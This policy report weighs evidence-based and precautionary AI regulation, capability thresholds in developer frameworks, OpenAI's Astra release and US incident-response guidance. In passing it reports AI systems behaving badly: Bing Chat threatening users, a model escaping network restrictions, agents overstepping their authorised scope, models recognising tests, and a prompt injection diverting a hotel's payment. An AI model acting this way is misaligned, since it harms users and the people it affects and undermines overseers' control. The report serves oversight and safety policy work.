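Evidence of harm from AI arrives late because research takes longer than releasing a new model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this evidence is also biased, so a policymaker who follows it will neglect certain kinds of harm.

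Evidence of harm can be biased because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on their causes. Evidence can also be biased because some effects are easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudice in its associations is harder to detect and can survive training that removes the open kind.

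A record of success can also mislead. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Those successes had helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28% (0.72⁹ is about 0.05). A company whose agents have handled nine difficult jobs without incident can't rule out a similar failure rate.

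Calls for more evidence can be a delaying tactic too. Casper and colleagues place quotations from arguments about tobacco in 1965, climate change in 1990 and AI in 2024 side by side, and it is hard to tell which is which. They also object that five of the 17 authors of a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article didn't list. (The article later added a general note about unlisted affiliations.)

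The comparison with the tobacco industry is less damaging than it appears, because by 1965 large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer and the industry was disputing evidence that existed. For the worst harms from agents, much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and a person who owns company shares may be right to say so. Casper and colleagues argue more persuasively that waiting for proof of harm before requiring disclosure makes the proof harder to obtain.

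### Early rules are easier to change than entrenched systems

Repealing a rule that turns out to be unnecessary is easier than undoing dependence on a technology. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies, governments and militaries to deploy AI widely and cut back on expensive human checks. A hotel that has stopped checking its AI agent's payments, and has lost the staff who knew the suppliers, can't quickly restore those checks. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account gives this premise some support. They describe regulators as slow to deal with social media and recall that people in the early decades of the car didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

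But rules also become entrenched, and early ones may lock in the wrong categories. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all of insurance "high-risk". Deciding claims and reading text from scanned forms are both part of insurance, yet the difference in risk between them is greater than that between insurance and other industries. Similarly, a law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions gives nobody a reason to develop better supervision for agents that work mostly alone, because it places the same burden on a well-supervised agent as on an unsupervised one.

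Governments have a mixed record of correcting such mistakes. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed compulsory "backdoors" so that it could read private messages. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the public accepted the surveillance powers that the FBI gained after terrorists began using dynamite.

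This is the weakest of the four premises, because it depends on the rule's design. A reporting requirement that expires after three years unless lawmakers renew it is easy to drop, but one that creates a new agency and a profession of compliance consultants may never go away.

### What precaution costs

Restrictions also harm people, though those people are harder to identify than the victims of an attack. If developers train a model to refuse to look for security flaws, a hospital's technicians can't use it to find flaws in their own systems, while a well-funded attacker can train another model. Government caution can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people already ask private chatbots about taxes and welfare because governments have been slow to offer their own, and the private ones are less accountable.

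In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) concluded that AI isn't a normal technology, partly because even its developers don't know what risks will emerge. He thought this could justify extraordinary government action. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor named three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the better its justification should be, and that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

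That argument is serious for misuse, where a criminal is to blame and the company only made a tool. It is less convincing for overstepping, such as when an agent breaks into a stranger's systems without instructions. In that case, no criminal is operating the agent, no one is more responsible than the company that built or ran it, and the stranger's freedom also counts.

Casper and colleagues answer the point about cost by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registering a powerful model or reporting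 on its risks produces the missing evidence, and the main downside is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United Kingdom one. Critics may object that these measures would gradually lead to bans. Casper and colleagues reply that if that happened, it would be because the information the measures produced had persuaded people. This seems right in principle, though it assumes that officials read the documents, which would otherwise cost developers money without helping anyone.

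### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They doubt that a model can prevent its own misuse, because it often lacks the context. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. Email filters, staff training and a hotel's rule that somebody must phone the supplier to confirm a new bank account all work against the fraudster, even if the model writes the email.

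Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is computer security. Worms spread between machines on the early internet and caused billions of dollars of damage. People responded mainly by improving software and repairing it faster, without restricting who could own a computer. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites.

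They also argue that restrictions on powerful models gain little time, because freely available models are at most months behind the best ones. Nuclear weapons require dangerous materials that are hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. A country that relied on restrictions alone would be poorly protected when they failed.

The argument for resilience has gaps. Resilience works best when something is left to recover, so it helps least with the irreversible harms that worry Bengio and colleagues, who also expect capable enough systems to get around human-made defences. A few months can be valuable if defenders use them to make repairs, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves see some merit in evaluations before release for this reason. They consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this leaves schools and hospitals, or taxpayers, to pay for risks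 that others created.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have also neglected resilience. Building resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a restriction may need only one official's signature. A fair comparison would consider how governments would enforce restrictions and fund resilience in practice.

Few people on either side want only resilience or only risk management. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends no policies, but it treats resilience as important because other safeguards will sometimes fail. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly puts both at the centre of a national AI strategy.

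### A simple decision model

Much of this disagreement is about whether a warning would come in time. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much can depend on that question.

A hotel group keeps £1 million in an account that its purchasing agent can use. For £10,000, it could split the money equally between two accounts and give the agent access to only one. It could do this now or wait for a warning, such as news of a theft at another hotel.

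- *C* is the cost of preparing, £10,000.
- *L* is the loss without preparation, £1 million.
- *r* is the fraction of the loss that preparation prevents, 0.5.
- *p* is the probability that an agent will empty the account, 0.05.
- *q* is the probability that, if this is going to happen, a usable warning comes in time.

If the group acts now, it pays *C* and still risks losing half the money. Its average cost is

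C + p(1 − r)L = £10,000 + 0.05 × 0.5 × £1,000,000 = £35,000.

If it waits, it pays nothing unless the theft is coming. When a warning arrives in time, it pays *C* and loses half the money, and otherwise it loses everything. The average cost is

p[q(C + (1 − r)L) + (1 − q)L].

Acting now is cheaper when the second expression is larger than the first, which simplifies to

p(1 − q)rL > C(1 − pq).

The left side is the average loss from a theft that comes without a warning, which preparing now would prevent and waiting would not. The right side is the average saving from waiting. A group that waits pays *C* only if the theft is coming and it gets a warning, which has probability *pq*. In thousands of pounds, the condition is 25(1 − q) > 10(1 − 0.05q), so acting now is better if *q* is below 15/24.5, or about 0.61.

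| Chance of a timely warning | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £50,000 | £35,000 | Act now |
| 0.3 | £42,650 | £35,000 | Act now |
| 0.61 | About £35,000 | £35,000 | No difference |
| 0.9 | £27,950 | £35,000 | Wait |

A usable warning requires several things to go right, so a 61% chance of getting one is harder to reach than it sounds. If there is a 90% chance that somebody notices a sign of trouble, an 80% chance that enough time remains to prepare, and an 85% chance that the people in charge act on it, the chance of all three is about 61%.

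### What makes a timely warning more or less likely

*q* is lower when models can recognise tests, because the dangerous behaviour may first appear in real use. Fast progress lowers it by leaving less time to respond. Secrecy also lowers it, and the UN panel describes the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic". A clear warning sign is useless if nobody acts on it. OpenAI missed several in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

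Slow adoption raises *q* because small failures have time to appear before large ones. Better alarms also raise *q*. After its breach, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system that detects when agents cross important capability thresholds.

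Paying for better warnings can be cheaper than acting now or just waiting. Suppose the hotel group's chance of a timely warning, *q*, is 0.3, and £1,000 spent on monitoring would raise it to 0.7. Waiting would then cost an average of £32,850, or £33,850 including the monitoring, compared with £35,000 for acting at once. The same reasoning supports process regulation. It depends on the monitoring working, and a company that learns of a danger but keeps it secret doesn't raise *q* for anyone else.

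### Where the model fails

Nobody knows *p* for the most serious harms. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record and disagree by orders of magnitude. Differences that large can reverse the decision. The hotel group should wait if *p* is 0.5%, whatever *q* is, but if *p* is 50%, it should act unless the chance of a timely warning is above 98%.

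Waiting is sensible only if *p* is low or *q* is high, so refusing to estimate *p* doesn't avoid the problem. It may help to ask instead how likely the harm would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile. People who can't agree that a probability is 5% may still agree that it is above 0.4%.

The effect of a safeguard is often as uncertain as the danger. More than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist, but UN News (2026) reports that hardly anyone tests whether they work. Without such tests, any value for *r* is a guess.

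The model fails if *L* is infinite. It then justifies any measure with any chance of helping, whatever its drawbacks, and gives no way to choose between two opposite policies that are both meant to prevent extinction. This matters for AI because some people think restricting powerful AI would prevent a catastrophe, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it might make one more likely. A decision-maker can set a limit on *L*, or drop the multiplication and compare policies by whether they leave people able to correct a mistake.

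Measures can also cause harm. If dividing the money causes late payments that cost the group another £10,000, *C* doubles and the break-even value of *q* falls from 0.61 to 0.21. A measure that makes the original harm worse has a negative *r*, and no probability can justify it. False alarms raise the break-even value, because the group may wait and then pay for a measure it didn't need. If there is a 20% chance of a convincing warning when no theft is coming, the break-even value rises to about 0.69.

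### Measures worth taking under either view

Cheap measures need much less certainty about the future than expensive ones. With *q* at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the model gives the minimum probability of harm that justifies acting now.

| Cost of the measure | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|
| £1,000 | 0.4% |
| £10,000 | 3.9% |
| £100,000 | 33% |

A measure with other benefits can be justified with even less evidence of harm. If dividing the accounts would also save the hotel group £10,000 by preventing ordinary fraud and clerical mistakes, it would be worth doing even if agents never caused a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies "no regret", and people who are far more worried about AI recommend many of the same ones.

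| Measure | Who supports it | What one has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Bengio and colleagues, Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor | Better information about AI's harms would be useful |
| Technical expertise in government | The same three groups | Officials will have to make decisions about AI |
| Better security for hospitals, schools and power grids | Narayanan and Kapoor | Attacks will continue, with or without AI |
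| Licences to develop exceptionally capable systems | Bengio and colleagues | Such systems may arrive soon, and licensing would work |
| Encouraging the open release of powerful models | Narayanan and Kapoor, cautiously | Systems that people can't control are not close |

The last two rows both depend on a strong forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open release could make a superintelligent system harder to control, yet people often ask for proof only from those who want restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to be ready to change course. Because open release is irreversible, that would be easier for later models than for those already released.

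A government can also prepare an expensive measure without imposing it. Bengio and colleagues want governments to build the capacity for licensing now, and to write requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability and relax if progress slows.

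## How to tie preparation to capability thresholds

In an if-then commitment, a developer or a government names a capability, chooses a test for it, and promises that a particular safeguard will be ready by the time a model passes the test. The level of capability that automatically triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold. People who disagree about how soon agents will become dangerous can sign the same commitment, because sceptics don't expect to have to act on it soon.

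A hotel could make such a commitment for its purchasing agent. If a new model can open an account with an unfamiliar supplier and pay it without help in 9 of 10 trial runs, the bank must enforce the £500 cap on payments to new accounts before staff connect that model to the hotel's money. Even this simple commitment could fail, because the trial might use suppliers that are too easy to deal with, or the bank might need three months to set up the cap when the manager wants the new model on Monday.

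### Leaving enough time

Because safeguards take time to build, the threshold has to be well below the level at which agents become dangerous. Suppose that level is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of skilled work, and that horizons double every four months. The developer tests its models every six months and needs a year to build the safeguard. In the worst case, a model crosses the threshold the day after a test, and 18 months pass before the safeguard is ready. That is 4.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 23, so the threshold can be no higher than

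160 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 7 hours.

| How often the developer tests | Time to build the safeguard | Highest workable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | A year | 7 hours |
| Every month | A year | 17 hours |
| Every six months | None, because it already exists | 57 hours |

Building the safeguard in advance helps more than testing often. But when a model crosses a seven-hour threshold, the threshold will seem too low, because we assume that such a model is still far from dangerous. People inside the company will then want to raise the threshold.

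Google DeepMind deals with this with two levels. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" below its existing critical ones. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that a model at a tracked level gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk, before it reaches the critical level. A false alarm is less disruptive at the lower level, so the company has less reason to ignore an alarm there.

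### How three companies choose what to track

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published such policies, and capability thresholds are one element the policies share. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an unusually explicit rule for choosing which capabilities get thresholds. The company fully tracks a capability only if the risk from it meets five criteria. The last two columns of this table apply the criteria to two harms discussed earlier, and those entries are this report's judgements, not OpenAI's.

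| Criterion | Meaning | Rogue replication | Staff everywhere losing skills to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal path to severe harm | Yes | Perhaps |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | In parts | Poorly |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Disputed | Only in total |
| Net new | Nobody could do it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Yes | Partly |
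| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate, or no feasible measure can repair it | Possibly | Mostly not |

The fifth criterion excludes many slow harms, however large they become. The severity criterion excludes ordinary crime, since it would take tens of millions of £6,000 thefts to qualify. Anyone using OpenAI's list as a guide to what agents might do wrong would miss most of the incidents recorded so far. However, a framework for catastrophes needs strict criteria, and OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies.

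OpenAI considers three areas to meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk, and a Critical threshold, for capabilities that create a new kind of risk.

OpenAI puts autonomous replication on a secondary list of "research categories", along with long-range autonomy, which means carrying out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction. In April 2025 it judged that the threat models for both were not mature enough to make them tracked categories. Its planned response to replication is to convert it into a tracked category, so for now OpenAI has only promised to write a proper if-then commitment. The case for keeping replication on the secondary list has since weakened, because models have become much better at UK AISI's tests of the skills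 that replication requires.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in that version, saying that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi replied that the need for them "does not get OpenAI off the hook". That seems right for agents, because persuasion is a step in several paths to harm even if it rarely causes a catastrophe alone.

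Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for models whose stealth and awareness of their situation could let them undermine human control. The last of these comes closest to a threshold for loss of control, though DeepMind introduced it as exploratory.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on fixed triggers than it used to. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work. On autonomy, Anthropic watches for models that could commit serious sabotage because staff rely on them and give them wide access, and for models that could automate the work of whole research teams. The sabotage threshold is unusual because it depends on a model's access as well as its capability, so Anthropic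 could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Autonomy thresholds | AI self-improvement; replication and long-range autonomy only under research | Sabotage by trusted models; automated research | AI research; undermining human control |
| What follows | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Published assessment of the risk, sometimes with outside review | Proportionate measures at tracked levels, stricter ones at critical levels |

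At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says version 2 is clearly better than its predecessor but "totally inadequate" for misalignment. One complaint is that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it must be that a safeguard works. This gap is serious because the company can promise "sufficient" safeguards and decide afterwards what is sufficient.

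Version 2 is out of date by OpenAI's own account. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The most recent posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page on 10 November did not include a new edition. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its published rules, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken one.

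### What public rules add

A company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, but laws have begun to limit that freedom. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must look for sources of these risks in a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, which roughly correspond to means, motive and opportunity. An assessment should therefore cover whether an agent can copy itself, whether it tends to evade oversight, and what tools it can access. Signatories must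 also define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so they have to set the next threshold before the model reaches it.

The Code has already filled one gap in a company's own rules. In May 2026, a year after dropping persuasion from the risks it tracks, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with the Code and with California's law. The framework has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control.

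California was the first US state to pass a law on frontier models, and New York and Illinois have followed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework that includes their capability thresholds, follow it, and explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

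The Act's definition of catastrophic risk fits agents well because it includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and one that commits a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that did $50 billion of damage would be catastrophic under California's definition but too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

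But California lets developers choose their own thresholds, so a company with a vague threshold can comply easily. Loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face breach did not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

Two statements from September 2026 are voluntary. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI safety. The institution would set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, didn't sign. At the White House eight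 days later, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to restricted release

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra, then unreleased, did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Without waiting for a final answer, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

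The words "cannot rule out" place the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. OpenAI treated Astra as dangerous until tests could show otherwise, as it had done for biology in June 2025. A developer that waits for proof of danger leaves a model unprotected while testing continues.

As a precaution, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work itself. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

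On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI's post gives no number for "many". A company that wanted to avoid the Critical level could have argued that a browser and an operating system were too few. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the stricter reading, which the wording did not require.

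Release began two days later. A limited set of organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios reports that OpenAI admitted these limits would also block some legitimate work to fix security flaws.

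The public therefore got a model with Critical capabilities behind a set of barriers, one of which is refusal. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would still get at least one past Astra's refusals 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). A single answer is far from a completed attack, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. The safety of the release therefore depends on OpenAI's other layers, including classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts.

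It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by the time it declared the threshold crossed. A critic could point out that the framework also requires extra safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical, and that OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its safeguards sufficient.

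OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had updated the framework.

### When a commitment becomes expensive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained the industry's strongest pledge, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's reason was that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and a careful developer that stops alone may fall behind.

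If Anthropic were four months ahead of a less careful rival and paused for six months, the rival would lead by two months, and the most capable model in the world would have weaker safeguards. This argument against pausing holds only if the rival doesn't slow down too and Anthropic's lead makes the world safer. It also applies to almost any safeguard that takes time or money, so a company that accepts it has to explain why it keeps its other safeguards.

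Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports and a roadmap. A later version of the policy lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, request outside reviews of those reports. The roadmap's first goals weren't very demanding. On 2 April, 37 days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had met two of them. One was to launch some ambitious research projects, which Anthropic then replaced with more detailed goals. A good roadmap can still lead to more safety work than a pledge that nobody has to keep, but it gives outsiders fewer commitments to hold the company to.

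OpenAI did stop work several times. After the two-week pause in the summer, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September because a model in training had got past its network restrictions (OpenAI disclosed the length of the halt in November). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

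These pauses were short. If time horizons double every four months, 25 days of progress lengthens them by only about 15%. The pauses were valuable because of the repairs OpenAI made, such as disconnecting its training systems from the live internet.

Capability thresholds did not trigger most of these decisions. The Hugging Face breach and the first warnings about Astra led to the summer pause, another control incident caused the September halt, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed on conduct. OpenAI's framework sets High and Critical thresholds for what a model can do but none for how often it oversteps. There is a strong case for adding thresholds for overstepping. For example, a developer could promise not to release a model that oversteps in more than one in 1,000 realistic jobs. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 jobs without a violation, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The result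 would mean little if the model recognised the tests, so the developer would also have to count violations in internal use.

### Where thresholds fail

Some thresholds are written so that they can trigger only after the danger has arrived. One of OpenAI's two signs of Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means four, the company would make 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before meeting this threshold. OpenAI calls this sign a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI research scientist better than any human. But people could argue for months about whether a system meets that description, and the faster AI progresses, the more harmful that delay would be.

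Defenders of loose wording reply that nobody can foresee the right measurement, so experts need room for judgement. The Astra decision supports them, because a threshold of exactly ten broken systems might have delayed the designation. But judgement also depends on who exercises it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, which is a good argument for having someone independent confirm each threshold decision.

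Tests also become less useful as models improve. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so the company had to build a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not by how much. Tests that are too easy also stop being useful for showing that a model is below a threshold, so a careful developer will increasingly say it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed one. This errs on the side of safety only while the developer keeps the safeguards in place, and each extra restriction on a harmless model gives its staff another reason to want the rule changed.

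The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in when OpenAI's framework requires safeguards. Most safeguards for a High-level model are due before release or before large-scale internal use, but an evaluation can happen earlier than either. OpenAI says its safeguards for released products would have prevented the breach, but the agents ran without them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. Any framework that ties safeguards to estimated capability has this weakness, because a model whose capability is underestimated won't get the safeguards it needs.

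Defenders of thresholds can answer that they should apply earlier, and OpenAI has partly done this by requiring monitoring of all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at Sol's level or above. A simpler remedy is a minimum set of safeguards that applies regardless of any threshold. For example, a hotel can deny an agent unlimited access to its bank account without first measuring the agent's skill.

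Rivals that make no commitment are harder to deal with. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High- or Critical-level system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release, acknowledge the change to its safeguards publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) contrasts this provision with OpenAI's earlier rule, which barred the release of any model above "medium" risk.

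Those conditions would prevent a sudden collapse of standards but could allow a gradual decline. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100, OpenAI is at 90, and a rival releases a similar model at 50. OpenAI could move to 60 and argue that the danger already exists. If two other companies have the same clause, they could then lower their safeguards too, and the least careful developer would have set the standard for everyone. Defenders say that refusing to adjust would put careful companies out of the market without making anyone safer, because the dangerous model would be available anyway. This is true when the rival's model is as capable and as easy to get, but much less true when the rival is slightly behind or charges more.

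Both companies propose to solve this problem with rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic now presents some of its old commitments as recommendations for the whole industry, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. A shared standard would remove the excuse that a rival hasn't committed, provided someone outside the companies can check whether each one complies.

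## How to get ready to detect, stop and report an incident

An agent can overstep even when its developer has kept every commitment it made. Somebody then has to notice, stop the agent and tell the people it affected. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on how to do this, titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*.

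The title contains "super intelligence" because an executive order directs US agencies to use this term, or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term applies regardless of how intelligent a system is, so an agent that orders chairs for a hotel is also an SI agent.

| Stage | Practices |
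|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. People who are ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Checking and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Stopping the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting |
| Report | 8. Telling affected parties. 9. Telling the government. 10. Telling the public |

All ten are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

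Researchers have mostly not tested whether these practices lead to good outcomes. The practices draw on ordinary computer security, and *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian news article, describes them as a checklist of existing methods. Security teams have used these methods for years, which is partly reassuring, but mostly against human intruders and ordinary software. The closest thing to direct evidence is the simulations by Wang and colleagues, where some defences did much worse once the researchers changed the situation to get around them.

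### What counts as an incident

The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. These limits can be implicit, so if a hotel's purchasing agent opened a credit account, that could be a control incident even if the hotel had never written a rule against it. An incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

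A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. For example, if the purchasing agent tried to apply for credit but the lender's website was down, the hotel would lose nothing, but it would learn the same thing as if the application had gone through.

An incident is a cybersecurity incident if its target is a computer system or the information on it, and a control incident if its source is an AI system. Some incidents are both, such as when an agent breaks into a stranger's network, but a control incident can also involve an unauthorised payment, a message to an outsider or the movement of a machine.

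"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies treat an agent that obeys a prompt injection as instructed, so the theft of the hotel's £6,000 through hidden text on a web page is not a control incident.

Two critics, both from companies that sell security products, object to this exclusion. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of Mitiga, calls it a blind spot. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, whose expert says the distinction is hard to apply. During an incident, investigators have an account, its permissions and a list of actions, but they often don't know what the agent was trying to do.

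BeyondTrust's argument is better, because on the first day the hotel would know only that £6,000 had gone to an unfamiliar account. The exclusion makes sense later, when somebody has to choose a repair, since hijacking and overstepping need different ones. NIST plans to cover attacks on AI when it updates its general guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Until then, an operator would do well to have one alarm and one set of first steps for both hijacking and overstepping, and to decide afterwards which it was.

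### Prepare

The first practice begins with least privilege, giving an agent access only to what its task needs. The agencies also recommend a strict list of permitted network destinations, a monitored gateway for that traffic, and, where possible, machines that the company uses once and discards. They tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. An ordinary office therefore needs more care than before. A forgotten password in a shared folder may do no harm for years because no employee has a reason to open the file, but a research agent may read the whole folder in a minute.

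Instructions to an agent should state the limits of its task. This is a weak safeguard because the agent can forget or ignore them, but it takes almost no effort and makes it easier to tell afterwards whether the agent overstepped its limits or misunderstood the task.

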